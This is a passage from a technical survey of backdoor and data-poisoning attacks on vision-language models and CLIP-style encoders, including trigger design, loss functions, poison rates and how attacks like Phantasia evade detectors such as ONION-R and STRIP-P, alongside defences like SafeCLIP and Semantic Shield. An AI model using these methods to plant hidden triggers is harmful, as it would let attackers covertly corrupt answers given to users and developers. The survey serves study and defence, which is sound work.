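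The trigger word is easier to learn than the patch because it reaches the model intact, while the patch first passes through a fixed object detector that was not trained to recognise it. If every poisoned example contains both triggers, the model can reduce its loss by relying on the word alone. Walmer and colleagues therefore divided the poisoned data into three equal groups. The first had both triggers and the answer "wallet". The second had only the patch and the third only the word, and both kept their correct answers. Training on the second and third groups penalises the model for answering "wallet" when only one trigger is present.

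The backdoor was meant to need both a word and a patch. With plain coloured patches, however, the word alone set it off in almost 30 per cent of tests on VQAv2 when 1 per cent of the training data was poisoned. Walmer and colleagues then adjusted each patch's pixels until the object detector reported a chosen object and attribute wherever it found something in the picture. With the best patch, which imitated purple flowers, the backdoor worked in 98.3 per cent of tests when both triggers were present and in 1.1 per cent when only the word was. These figures are averages over eight training runs of a small VQA model.

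The attacker in this work also supplies a trained model, although Walmer and colleagues used the default training settings and left the detector unchanged. To trigger the backdoor deliberately, someone has to control both the image and the wording of the question. Someone who only posts a patched image online would have to wait for a user to start a question with "consider".

### Getting a trigger through a frozen encoder

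Instruction-tuned VLMs have a similar problem, because developers usually keep the vision encoder fixed. *VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang et al., 2024) studied it in OpenFlamingo, where the language model is also fixed and only the layers connecting it to the encoder are trained. With an ordinary patch, a poisoned picture and its clean original have almost the same features but different target answers. The two examples give the connecting layers conflicting updates, so the model learns the backdoor poorly or not at all.

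VL-Trojan changes the trigger to suit the encoder. A small network generates a patch that minimises

$$\alpha\,\big[\cos(F(\hat I), F(I)) + \cos(F(\hat I), G(c))\big] \;-\; \beta\,\cos(F(\hat I), F(\hat I'))$$

averaged over the poisoned examples. $F$ and $G$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $\hat I$ is the picture $I$ with the patch added, $c$ is its correct text, and $\hat I'$ is another patched picture. The cosine measures how closely two sets of features point in the same direction. The first part moves patched pictures away from their originals and from their correct descriptions, and the second makes all the patched pictures resemble one another. Shadowcast alters a picture to give it the features of another subject, whereas VL-Trojan gives patched pictures a region of feature space of their own.

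The text trigger is a short string of characters. A search program builds it one character at a time, choosing the characters that make the features of the altered question differ most from those of the original question.

Liang and colleagues poisoned 116 examples, 0.5 per cent of an image-description dataset, by replacing each answer with a sentence such as "The image depicts a photo of a banana." On COCO captioning, the poisoned OpenFlamingo mentioned the target in 99.8 per cent of tests, compared with 37.3 per cent for a BadNets patch. With only 23 poisoned examples, it still mentioned the target in more than 80 per cent. These results are for captioning, so they do not show how well the attack works on specific questions about a picture.

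A further experiment supports the explanation based on features. At a poison rate of 0.25 per cent, a BadNets patch succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time. A patch designed only to separate poisoned features from clean ones succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and one designed only to make patched pictures resemble each other succeeded 17 per cent of the time. A patch designed to do both reached 97 per cent.

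The attacker needs the victim's vision encoder for this to work well. Liang and colleagues also designed patches on three other CLIP encoders and used them against OpenFlamingo at the original 0.5 per cent. Two succeeded about 1 per cent of the time and the third 65 per cent. Adding the text trigger raised all three above 97 per cent. With the right encoder, an attacker can therefore trigger the backdoor by controlling only the picture, but otherwise generally needs to control the question too.

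### When users' pictures differ from the poisoned ones

An attacker who prepares a dataset may not know what pictures people will later submit. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), a team with some of the same members, examined this problem in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, again mainly with OpenFlamingo and captioning. They used an image generator to restyle the training pictures, poisoned 5 per cent of the examples and tested the model on photographs in their usual style.

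The BadNets patch succeeded on only 8 per cent of COCO photographs after training on one restyled set and 14 per cent after training on another. The blended pattern still succeeded on 98 to 99 per cent. The patch became effective again when as little as a tenth of the training set kept its original style. Liang and colleagues conclude that, with restyled pictures alone, the model failed to separate the patch from the style around it. An attacker may therefore gain more from including some ordinary photographs in the training set than from designing a better patch.

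Text triggers varied in the same way. Strings of rare symbols kept working when the team lengthened or shortened the training questions, but a trigger based on a particular writing style did not.

The team used these results to design MABA, which adds a half-transparent yellow oval to the picture as a trigger. The oval covers the regions that support the correct answer. MABA finds these regions with an attribution method, which estimates which parts of an image most affect the output. A second version also puts symbols around important words in the question. An attacker must edit the picture to trigger the first version, and must also control the question to trigger the second.

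Liang and colleagues score each attack by roughly dividing its success on the users' pictures by its success on the attacker's, capped at 1. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would give every weakened attack a perfect score, but the tabulated values fit the ratio.) Averaged over three models and two styles, the BadNets patch scored 0.32, MABA's image version 0.68 and the blended pattern 0.99. MABA is less conspicuous than the blended pattern, but it did poorly on BLIP-2, one of the three models, scoring below 0.3 in both styles.

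Liang and colleagues report a 97 per cent success rate after poisoning only 700 examples (0.2 per cent) in a mixed training set of 350,000. They report rates up to this level for all the attacks they compared, including the plain patch. The result suggests that large mixed datasets are vulnerable to many triggers, but it is not evidence that MABA is better than the others.

### What the attacker can make the model write

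An attacker chooses the trigger and the output separately. *BackdoorVLM* sorts the possible outputs by what the poisoned model gets wrong, and four of its categories involve ordinary questions about images.

The first is a fixed refusal, as in the earlier example with the made-up word. Every poisoned example has the same answer, so the model only has to learn one sentence.

An attack is harder for users to recognise when the model adds a sentence to a correct answer instead of giving a wrong one. For example, a model asked how many people are in a photograph might correctly say four, then add an advertisement or a coded signal. A user who checked the count against the photograph would find no mistake.

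When an attack swaps concepts, the model replaces one thing with another throughout an otherwise sensible answer. In one example from *CBV*, a backdoored LLaVA-1.5 describes a photograph of three people having a meal as three dogs sharing a meal. Swapping a concept is harder than causing a refusal, because the false concept has to fit the rest of a sentence that differs for every picture.

The last of the four is a description of a different image. The trigger makes the model respond to any picture as though it were one the attacker chose in advance. For example, a street, a kitchen and a medical scan could all be described as the same beach. *BackdoorVLM* calls this a "perceptual hijack". Unlike a swapped concept, it leaves nothing from the user's picture in the answer.

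Backdoors can also target a model's safety training. In ImgTrojan, a trigger image makes the model follow harmful requests that it would normally refuse.

### Backdoors with truthful text

Most of these attacks leave visible evidence in the training data because the poisoned examples pair pictures with wrong answers. A clean-label backdoor must use only correct text to train the model to give a wrong answer. *CBV* does this by combining a trigger with the kind of feature matching that Shadowcast uses.

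In the paper's main experiments, the attacker tries to make the model call people dogs when the trigger is present. The text has to stay true and still teach the word "dog", so the attacker starts with a picture of a dog and keeps its existing caption or answer. The attacker then alters the picture so that its features move towards those of a person with the trigger added. Training links those features to "dog", so the model later gives the same answer for a photograph of a person with the trigger. Photographs of people without the trigger lack part of that pattern, and the clean data still describes them correctly.

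The trigger is a faint pattern of pixel changes that works on any picture. The attacker computes it once, using CLIP, by searching for a small change that makes many images match their captions less well. To make each poisoned picture, the method adds noise to the original and removes it again with a diffusion model, the kind of program that generates images from noise. At every step $s$, the model's estimate of how to remove the noise, receives two corrections:

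$$s' = s + \lambda_I \nabla S_I + \lambda_T \nabla S_T$$

$S_I$ is the similarity between the features of the picture being generated and those of the triggered image, and $S_T$ is the generated picture's similarity to the text paired with the triggered image. The gradients $\nabla S_I$ and $\nabla S_T$ show which changes would increase each similarity, and the two $\lambda$ values weight the gradients. A mask limits the changes to the region that an image classifier relies on most, which leaves the background unchanged.

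At a poison rate of 5 per cent on VQAv2, the attack succeeded 84.9 per cent of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B and between 83.6 and 85.9 per cent across four VLMs. Five earlier clean-label methods, most of them designed for image classifiers, stayed below 14 per cent in the same test. The attack needs a fairly high poison rate: at 2 per cent, it succeeded only about 60 per cent of the time on LLaVA-1.5. It also reduced that model's ordinary VQA accuracy from 78.2 to 74.9 per cent, a drop that a careful developer might notice.

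The poisoned pictures keep their correct text, but they are not close copies of the originals. They score 0.71 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. *CBV* aims for pictures that look natural by themselves, which would make them harder to notice for a reviewer who sees only the poisoned set, but one who could compare it with the original dataset would find the altered images easily.

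To use the backdoor, the attacker must add the pixel pattern to the image file that the model receives. The wording of the question does not matter. A plain patch works nearly as well as the pattern, with 78 per cent success on VQA compared with 82 per cent. The feature matching in the training pictures therefore seems to matter more than the exact trigger.

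## What changes when the attacker also controls training?

Fine-tuning a large VLM can take hundreds to thousands of GPU-hours. Tran and Nguyen (2026) note in *Phantasia* that many organisations therefore rely on other parties' models, checkpoints or fine-tuning services. A victim may download a complete VLM or only part of one, such as a vision encoder or an adapter (a small set of weights that connects or adjusts larger ones). Either way, someone else has run the training and the victim can only test the result.

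Because these are training-level attacks, a high success rate does not show that planted data alone would work. The main tests of two of them, TrojVLM and VLOOD, also used training sets that were 10 and 50 per cent poisoned data. Comparisons within these studies are more informative, and in several of them the special training methods do little to plant the backdoor and more to hide it.

### A fixed phrase inside a correct answer

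*TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker has all the training data and runs the training. When the trigger is present, the model inserts a fixed piece of text into an answer that otherwise fits the picture. The text can be a word such as "banana", a sentence boasting about the attack, or a web address.

Lyu and colleagues mainly attacked BLIP-2, a VLM from 2023. It uses a larger adapter, the Q-Former, instead of a simple projector. The Q-Former condenses each image into 32 vectors for the language model. They trained only this adapter, so a victim could get the backdoor by downloading the adapter alone.

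To make each poisoned example, they put a patch of 20 by 20 pixels on the picture and inserted the target text at a random position in the correct answer. These broken sentences can damage the model's language. After training with the ordinary loss alone, the model sometimes repeated the target text or wrote nonsense such as "eating a spoon". TrojVLM therefore adds a semantic preservation loss:

$$L_{SP} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\hat e_i, e_i)$$

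Here $e_i$ is the vector for the correct $i$-th token and $\hat e_i$ is the vector the model predicts. The training program averages this over the clean and the poisoned examples separately and adds both averages to the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the exact token, so it penalizes a near-synonym as much as an unrelated word. The new term penalizes a near-synonym less, which encourages the model to stay close to the intended meaning.

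The table gives the VQA results for the boastful sentence and for a plain BadNets patch. Lyu and colleagues removed the target text before computing the VQA score, which measures agreement with human answers.

| Dataset | Model | Score without trigger | Score with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | Unpoisoned | 45.0 | – | – |
| OK-VQA | BadNets patch | 45.0 | 39.8 | 99.6% |
| OK-VQA | TrojVLM | 43.4 | 45.7 | 98.1% |
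| VQAv2 | Unpoisoned | 66.1 | – | – |
| VQAv2 | BadNets patch | 65.2 | 62.5 | 94.1% |
| VQAv2 | TrojVLM | 65.5 | 66.2 | 99.6% |

TrojVLM's clearest advantage is in the quality of the rest of the answer, but even this may be only partly due to its new loss function. When Lyu and colleagues removed that function, the success rate on OK-VQA fell by at most 1.3 percentage points and the VQA score by at most 1.8 points.

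The plain patch did far better here than in Zhong and colleagues' tests, where a square in the corner succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. Size explains some of the difference, because TrojVLM's patch covers almost 0.8 per cent of the image, about six times the share in the earlier example. But TrojVLM still succeeded in 79 per cent of OK-VQA tests with a 10-by-10-pixel patch and in 60 per cent with a 5-by-5 one. The models and poison rates also differed, though the poison rate probably matters less, because TrojVLM still succeeded 97.4 per cent of the time when its rate was halved to 5 per cent.

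Another experiment shows that the backdoor needs only a small part of the image. Lyu and colleagues kept only the 1 per cent of image tokens that contained the trigger and set the rest to zero. In their example, the model wrote the target sentence, followed by a stock description of a man in a white shirt and black trousers. When they set every token to zero, it wrote only the stock description.

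### Working without the victim's data

A supplier may have a trained model but not the data used to train it. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes VLOOD, an attack designed for this case. The attacker takes 3,000 examples from a different public dataset and makes a poisoned copy of each, adding a small patch to the picture and the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection" to the answer.

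With half of the data poisoned, planting the backdoor is easy. In a captioning test on BLIP-2, training with the ordinary loss made the attacker's phrase appear for 99.9 per cent of triggered pictures. It also appeared for 62.7 per cent of clean ones, which would expose the attack almost at once. VLOOD adds two loss terms and a weighting rule to keep the phrase out of answers about clean pictures and to protect the quality of the answers.

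Clean knowledge preservation compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. For each clean input, it penalises differences between the two models' output probabilities:

$$L_{CKP} = \mathrm{KL}\big(F(I,x)\,\|\,\tilde F(I,x)\big)$$

$F$ is the original model, $\tilde F$ is the model being trained, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The attacker does not need the original training data for this, because the original model provides the behaviour to copy.

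Conceptual consistency preservation applies only to poisoned examples. It measures the distance between the vectors of the predicted tokens and those of the desired answer, which is the correct answer with the phrase inserted. Like TrojVLM's extra loss, it is meant to keep the rest of the answer faithful to the picture.

Dynamic weighting balances the clean and poisoned parts of the loss:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,(L_{\text{clean}} + L_{CKP}) + \lambda\,(L_{\text{poison}} + L_{CCP})$$

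If the model does better on clean examples than on poisoned ones, the program increases $\lambda$, which gives the poison more weight. In the opposite case, it reduces $\lambda$.

Lyu and colleagues tested the parts of VLOOD separately on captioning. The unpoisoned model scored 113.5 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions.

| Training loss | Phrase with trigger | Phrase without trigger | Caption score without trigger |
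|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 99.9% | 62.7% | 111.9 |
| + clean knowledge | 0.0% | 0.0% | 114.0 |
| + conceptual consistency | 99.9% | 85.2% | 107.6 |
| + dynamic weighting | 99.9% | 0.0% | 104.0 |
| + both loss terms, fixed weights | 0.0% | 0.0% | 114.1 |
| VLOOD (all three) | 99.9% | 0.0% | 115.0 |

Clean knowledge preservation erases the backdoor unless something offsets it. Dynamic weighting keeps the backdoor and confines it to pictures containing the trigger, but it lowers caption quality. The two loss terms restore that quality.

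Another test in the same paper makes the role of each part less certain. Lyu and colleagues replaced the two new terms with second copies of the ordinary clean and poisoned losses. According to the published formula, the resulting loss is just twice the one used in the dynamic-weighting row, so the results should be similar. Instead, the phrase appeared for 98.5 per cent of clean pictures. The results for VLOOD as a whole are therefore more reliable than the explanation of what each part contributes.

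For VQA, Lyu and colleagues trained on VQAv2 and tested on OK-VQA, then did the reverse. VLOOD succeeded in 97.7 per cent of OK-VQA tests and 98.3 per cent of VQAv2 tests. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 2.1 per cent of OK-VQA cases and 0.7 per cent of VQAv2 cases. The corresponding rates for a BadNets patch trained on the same kind of data were 5.8 and 14.7 per cent. With the trigger present, the rest of the answer scored 43.1 on OK-VQA and 56.6 on VQAv2.

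The attacker's lack of the original data still lowered the VQA score on clean pictures, from 45.0 to 39.4 on OK-VQA and from 66.1 to 60.9 on VQAv2. A buyer who knew the original model's scores could notice this drop, but one who saw only the backdoored model might not.

### Changing single words or the vision encoder

An attacker can also make a much smaller edit by training the model to replace one chosen word with another when the trigger is present (*BadToken*; Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2025). A driving assistant might call a red traffic light green and describe the rest of the scene correctly. The trigger has no effect if the answer would not have contained "red". To teach the model this condition, the attacker also trains it on pictures that contain the trigger but have normal answers. A second version adds text at a fixed position, such as a harmful drug recommendation after a correct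 description of a patient's condition.

BadToken trains the whole model, including the vision encoder. Its loss therefore includes a term that keeps the features of clean pictures close to those from a frozen copy of the original encoder and projector. Yuan and colleagues report high success rates on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, but their test sets for captioning and VQA contained only 100 examples each, so a single answer changes a rate by one percentage point.

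BadVision changes only the vision encoder. Liu and Zhang (*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, 2025) choose a target image and search for a faint pixel pattern that moves any picture's features towards those of the target. They then fine-tune the encoder to bring the features of pictures with the pattern even closer to the target's, while leaving those of clean pictures almost unchanged. Any VLM built on the encoder inherits the backdoor, even if its developer trains the rest on clean data. The result is a perceptual hijack, and the model can keep answering follow-up questions about the target image. Liu and Zhang report a success rate above 99 per cent.

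In BadVision, control of training makes the attack possible. Liu and Zhang also tried two published data-poisoning methods on two CLIP encoders. They measured the similarity between the features of triggered pictures and those of the target, where 1 is a perfect match. The largest increase was from 0.232 to 0.265. The two poisoning methods can make a classifier choose a wrong label, but a VLM uses much more detailed features, which a data poisoner cannot set precisely.

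### How easily fixed phrases give an attack away

Lyu and colleagues tested VLOOD against two detectors that look for unusual internal features. One found only 3.57 per cent of the poisoned samples, and the attack still succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time after either was used. Tran and Nguyen argue that such results overstate how hard these attacks are to detect, because a fixed phrase is easy to find in the model's output. They adapted one defence from text-only models and another from image classifiers.

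The text defence, ONION-R, uses a separate language model to calculate an answer's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is. It removes each word in turn and checks how far the perplexity falls. Removing a word that doesn't belong causes a large fall, so ONION-R deletes such words and repeats the process, then deletes anything left between them. This cut TrojVLM's success rate from 98.2 to 1.8 per cent and VLOOD's from 93.2 to 2.9 per cent.

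This is strong evidence that ONION-R works against the phrases in those two attacks, but phrases like "bad model with backdoor injection" are unusually conspicuous because they rarely appear in picture captions. A fluent advertisement at the end of an answer would probably raise the perplexity less. The comparison also reports only attack success rates, not how often ONION-R would delete words from answers without an inserted phrase.

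The image defence, STRIP-P, blends the user's picture with other pictures and asks the model the same question each time. Normal answers change with the blend, but if a trigger controls the output, the model keeps repeating the attacker's sentence and its perplexity stays low. Tran and Nguyen report that STRIP-P separated nearly all poisoned pictures from clean ones for the AnyDoor and Shadowcast attacks.

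In their original forms, AnyDoor attacks a model in use without poisoning its training, and Shadowcast poisons training data without a trigger, so neither is a standard trained backdoor. Tran and Nguyen classify Shadowcast's trigger as noise, so they must have tested an adapted version. Their result does not show that STRIP-P would detect Xu and colleagues' original trigger-free attack.

### Answering a different question

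Tran and Nguyen's own attack, Phantasia, has no fixed phrase. When the trigger is present, the model ignores the user's question and answers one that the attacker chose in advance. With $G(I)$ for the triggered picture, $x$ for the user's question and $x_t$ for the hidden one, the aim is

$$f(G(I), x) = f(I, x_t)$$

Phantasia's answer still depends on what the picture shows. In the main VQA tests, the hidden question is which colours are most prominent, so a beach and a forest produce different answers. This lets the attack escape both defences. ONION-R removed no words from Phantasia's answers, and when STRIP-P blended in other pictures, the answers changed much as normal answers do. STRIP-P still caught the attack when the hidden question produced the wrong form of answer, such as a short phrase when the user expected a full description.

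Even without a defence, a user may notice that something is wrong, for example when they ask how many people are in a photograph and receive a list of colours. The attack is more dangerous when the model answers a question similar to the one asked. In one of Tran and Nguyen's hypothetical cases, a driving system asks for the closest object and the model names the second closest.

Training uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns to answer the hidden question about triggered pictures. The student then learns to give those answers in response to users' questions, while extra losses train it to match the teacher's word probabilities and attend to the same image regions.

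With BLIP, a smaller VLM, Phantasia reached an ASR of 55.2 per cent on VQAv2 and 73.1 per cent on OK-VQA. On OK-VQA it reached 68.5 per cent with BLIP-2 and 43.1 per cent with LLaVA. Tran and Nguyen base these figures on how similar the output is to a reference answer, so they are not comparable with rates that count an exact phrase. On one captioning dataset, the similarity measure gave an ASR of only 20.4 per cent, although a separate automatic judge found that every triggered output followed the hidden instruction.

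The teacher adds little to these scores. A BadNets-style baseline, fine-tuned on clean and poisoned pairs without a teacher, reached 52.9 and 72.7 per cent with BLIP and was at most three points behind Phantasia with the two larger models. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the choice of poisoned answers. A data supplier could also write such answers, but these experiments used equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples.

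### A trigger spread across the whole picture

Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, hide the trigger instead of the output. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which gives its strength, and a phase, which gives its position. Phase carries most of the picture's visible structure, so FreqDoor leaves it alone and mixes in amplitudes from a second image:

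$$\tilde A = (1-M)\,A_c + M\,\big[(1-\alpha)A_c + \alpha A_s\big]$$

$A_c$ and $A_s$ are the amplitudes of the clean image and the second image, $M$ selects a band of frequencies, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the mixture. Converted back into pixels, the result looks nearly the same as the clean image but has a faint pattern throughout.

In FreqDoor, the attacker trains only the projector or adapter, using clean and poisoned pairs in a 60:40 ratio and a semantic preservation loss like TrojVLM's. On VQAv2, the attack succeeded in 99.6 per cent of tests with BLIP-2, 92.4 per cent with InstructBLIP and 79.6 per cent with LLaVA. On OK-VQA, the rates were 98.1, 85.9 and 89.6 per cent, in the same order. The poisoned model's VQA score was at most about two points lower on triggered pictures than on clean ones, but this comparison does not show how much the training itself reduced the model's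 accuracy.

How easily detectors find the trigger depends on the model. With thresholds set to flag about 5 per cent of clean pictures, Beatrix caught 58 per cent of triggered pictures on BLIP-2, and STRIP caught 60 per cent. On LLaVA, Beatrix did no better than chance, and STRIP flagged more clean pictures than triggered ones. However, blurring the pictures cut the attack's success on LLaVA from 98.4 to 8.5 per cent in one captioning test. Prodhan and colleagues' attack also inserts a predefined text into the answer, so a filter such as ONION-R might flag the output even when detectors miss the trigger.

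An attacker who has the model's weights can also change them directly instead of training on poisoned examples. Yuan and colleagues trace this approach to early work on model poisoning.

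## Can poison enter before or after instruction tuning?

Outsiders may supply data for two other training stages. Contrastive pretraining, which produces the vision encoder, uses huge collections of web images that almost nobody checks, but an attacker there cannot control how developers later use the encoder. Preference tuning uses far smaller datasets in which someone has compared the answers, so a plainly wrong preference is more likely to be noticed.

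### How a mismatched pair changes an encoder

Let $s_{jk}$ be the similarity between the features of image $j$ and text $k$ in a batch of $N$ pairs. The contrastive loss, as Ishmam and Thomas (2024), in *Semantic Shield*, write it, is equivalent to

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right]$$

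The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image $j$, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for text $j$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

The "right" caption is simply the one paired with the image in the training data. Suppose a batch of 1,024 pairs includes a photograph of a dog with a caption about basketball. If the photograph is equally similar to all 1,024 captions, the first term of its loss is about 6.9. With a temperature of 0.1, raising its similarity to the basketball caption by 0.8 cuts that term to about 0.3. Training therefore makes the dog photograph and the basketball caption more similar.

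The model can match a poisoned photograph to its caption by moving the photograph's features towards the caption's or the caption's towards the photograph's. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), the first study of such attacks on models like CLIP, needed the photograph's features to move. It therefore paired the photograph with many different captions that all mentioned basketball, so that shifting one picture's features would lower the loss more easily than shifting every caption's. For a backdoor, the study put the same small patch on many different pictures, so that the patch was the only thing they had in common.

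In CLIP models trained from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, three poisoned pairs put the chosen photograph in the attacker's class, out of 1,000 possible classes, 40 per cent of the time. In a set of 15 million, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20 per cent of the time. These are very small numbers, but the attack changes the result only for one photograph that the attacker already has, not for a whole category such as dogs.

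The backdoor needed more poison, but it works on any picture with the patch, which covered about 0.5 per cent of the image. With 300 poisoned pairs, 0.01 per cent of the data, it succeeded about half the time. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that this poisoning rate is far below what backdoors in supervised learning need, and it uses Carlini and Terzis's set-up for its own tests.

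Carlini and Terzis also varied the amount of clean data, which has not been tested for Shadowcast. They measured the backdoor's effect by how similar the features of patched pictures became. With 300 poisons, the effect was about the same whether the training set had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, the effect persisted up to a million pairs but weakened at 2 and 3 million. Within this range, the number of poisons mattered more than their share of the data, as long as there were enough of them. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. A model with a million weights never learned the patch, while one with 30 million learned it every time.

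Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, extended the attack from one photograph to a whole class. They poisoned the fine-tuning of an existing CLIP model, which is cheaper than pretraining and probably easier to attack, since the training set is much smaller. In one test, they paired captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes, then searched for images using new captions about sheep. With 125 poisoned pairs (0.08 per cent of the training set), an aeroplane was in the first five results for 86 per cent of queries, up from 9 per cent. The aeroplane pictures in the test were also new, so the model had linked the two classes rather than just memorising pairs.

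The same attack was weaker on COCO, where Yang and colleagues tried to make searches for boats return images of dogs. Even with 1,420 poisoned pairs (0.24 per cent of the training data), a dog appeared in the first ten results for only 52 per cent of queries, up from 12 per cent before poisoning.

### Poisoning only the captions

These attackers took their false captions from existing data, but many classes have too few captions, and a caption may describe a background that has little to do with the class. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) creates better captions and leaves the pictures unchanged.

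Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a dog to count as a boat. The method starts with real captions about boats and tries removing every possible combination of a few words from each. For each caption, it keeps the shortened version that best fits the original picture while least resembling "boat", and treats that as the background. It then ranks the captions by how close their backgrounds are to the idea of a boat, so a boat in a harbour would rank above a boat in a car park.

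The method generates more captions by adding 0.3 times a picture's features to its caption's features, then using a small decoder to turn the result back into sentences. A filter keeps the sentences that have the fewest words in common. The attacker doesn't need the victim's model. Yao and colleagues generated the captions with OpenAI's public CLIP and used them against a CLIP model with a different kind of vision encoder.

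In one attack, researchers paired each of 24 photographs with 35 false captions about a random class and added these pairs to a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. The attack succeeded on 23 of the 24 photographs, compared with 15 when the captions were made with the earlier method of Yang and colleagues. Success levelled off beyond about 35 captions per photograph.

Yao and colleagues also planted backdoors with the trigger in the text. They paired photographs of boats with captions about other things and added a rare word or a fixed sentence to each caption. Searches containing the trigger then returned boats, whatever else the query described. The usual measure is Hit@k, which counts how often the attacker's pictures appear among the first $k$ results. On Conceptual Captions, 50 to 75 poisoned pairs raised Hit@5 and Hit@10 above 80 per cent. On a noisier dataset, 75 pairs were needed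 for the word and 250 for the sentence. ONION, the text filter on which Tran and Nguyen based ONION-R, detected only about 3 per cent of the captions with the trigger sentence.

The models attacked in these tests were weak. Each was trained on a million image-text pairs, compared with 400 million for the original CLIP. Even without poison, they classified only 33 per cent of test pictures correctly on one dataset and 11 per cent on the other. Models that have learned so little may be easier to poison.

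### Does a poisoned encoder change a VLM's answers?

The evidence for this step is limited. The attacks on CLIP above were tested on classification and retrieval, neither of which involves a VLM that writes answers. The effect on a VLM built on CLIP would depend on which part of CLIP the poison changed.

A VLM such as LLaVA uses CLIP's vision encoder but not its text encoder. The trigger words in ToxicTextCLIP probably work mainly through the text encoder, because the boat photographs are ordinary and only the captions are unusual. If so, a VLM built from the poisoned CLIP model would lose most of the backdoor.

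Attacks that shift a picture's features have a better chance of surviving. But the contrastive loss compares one summary vector for the whole image with one for the text, while LLaVA uses separate features for 576 patches, so poison that shifts the summary vector a lot may shift the patch features much less.

Carlini and Terzis provide an indirect test by using their poisoned encoders in two ways. In zero-shot classification, the encoder compares a picture with the texts of the class names. With a linear probe, a small classifier learns the classes from the features of labelled photographs. The probe is closer to a VLM's projector, which also learns from image features without using CLIP's text encoder. When the attacker had targeted a single photograph, the probe was fooled whenever zero-shot classification was. A backdoor patch, however, could fool zero-shot classification but not the probe.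 Carlini and Terzis leave the reason open, but the patch may move a picture close to the word "basketball" without moving it close to the real photographs of basketball that the probe learned from.

BadVision shows that VLMs can inherit a backdoor from their encoder, but it shows this only for an attacker who controls the encoder's training. Liu and Zhang also tried data poisoning, without success. Their target was the full content of a particular image, which is much more demanding than a class name, so their failure does not rule out simpler effects.

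A few poisoned pairs could therefore plausibly make a later VLM misdescribe one particular photograph, but it is much less certain that a patch planted in the same way would work. Many laboratories have the compute to test this directly. Carlini and Terzis used about 100 GPU-hours to train one CLIP model on Conceptual Captions, and the test would then only require attaching a language model and asking it about the pictures.

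### Defences for contrastive pretraining

Most defences for this stage are designed to weaken the link between a poisoned image and its caption. Yao and colleagues describe and test three of them.

RoCLIP keeps a pool of text features during pretraining. It matches each image with the most similar text in the pool instead of the image's own caption. If a picture of a dog has a caption about basketball, RoCLIP will usually match the picture with a text about a dog, so the false pair has little effect.

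SafeCLIP first trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on text alone. After some joint training on image-text pairs, it uses a statistical model to separate the safe pairs from the suspicious ones, which it filters out.

Developers apply CleanCLIP after a model has been trained on poisoned data. They fine-tune its image and text encoders separately on clean data, which should weaken the association between a trigger and its target. In Yao and colleagues' test, this took ten passes through 100,000 clean image-text pairs.

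The table gives results on Conceptual Captions. In each cell, the first figure is for ToxicTextCLIP and the second is for a simpler attack that uses existing captions.

| Defence | One photograph: ASR | Trigger word: Hit@1 | Trigger sentence: Hit@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% / 62.5% | 92.7% / 72.1% | 98.7% / 64.4% |
| RoCLIP | 70.8% / 33.3% | 48.2% / 37.9% | 91.2% / 57.8% |
| SafeCLIP | 64.2% / 25.0% | 29.7% / 13.6% | 61.0% / 20.2% |
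| CleanCLIP | 75.0% / 45.8% | 90.7% / 66.7% | 86.6% / 56.3% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that these defences fail against their attack. That is fair for CleanCLIP, and for RoCLIP against the trigger sentence, but SafeCLIP cut the success of the trigger word by two thirds. RoCLIP's score against the trigger word overstates its protection, because a boat still appeared among the first five results in 90 per cent of searches. The comparison does not include how well the defended models did on ordinary tasks, so it is unclear whether SafeCLIP made the model worse at them.

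Ishmam and Thomas's Semantic Shield checks whether the details that a caption implies are visible in the picture. A language model lists these details for each caption or object class, such as paws or fur for a dog. Training then teaches the encoder to link each detail to the patches that show it, and penalises the encoder for relying on patches that match no detail, which should include a trigger patch in the corner.

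The method also gives each pair a weight $\lambda_i$ in the contrastive loss, based on how well its picture matches the listed details:

$$L_{\text{weighted}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \lambda_i\, \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ stands for the contrastive terms of pair $i$. If an image of a dog is paired with a caption about a boat, little in the image should match a hull or a sail, so the pair gets less weight.

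Ishmam and Thomas tested the Semantic Shield defence on COCO and Flickr30k, two sets of captioned photographs, with backdoors in 0.01 per cent of the training data. On COCO, images with a visible patch retrieved the attacker's caption first in 91 per cent of tests without a defence, 5 per cent with CleanCLIP and 0.9 per cent with Semantic Shield. Two nearly invisible triggers succeeded in 100 per cent of tests without a defence, 36 and 8 per cent with CleanCLIP, and none with Semantic Shield. Semantic Shield also worked against poison without a trigger. After an attack linked pictures of dogs to captions about boats, a boat caption appeared among the first ten results for 82 per cent of dog pictures without the defence and 2.5 per cent with it.

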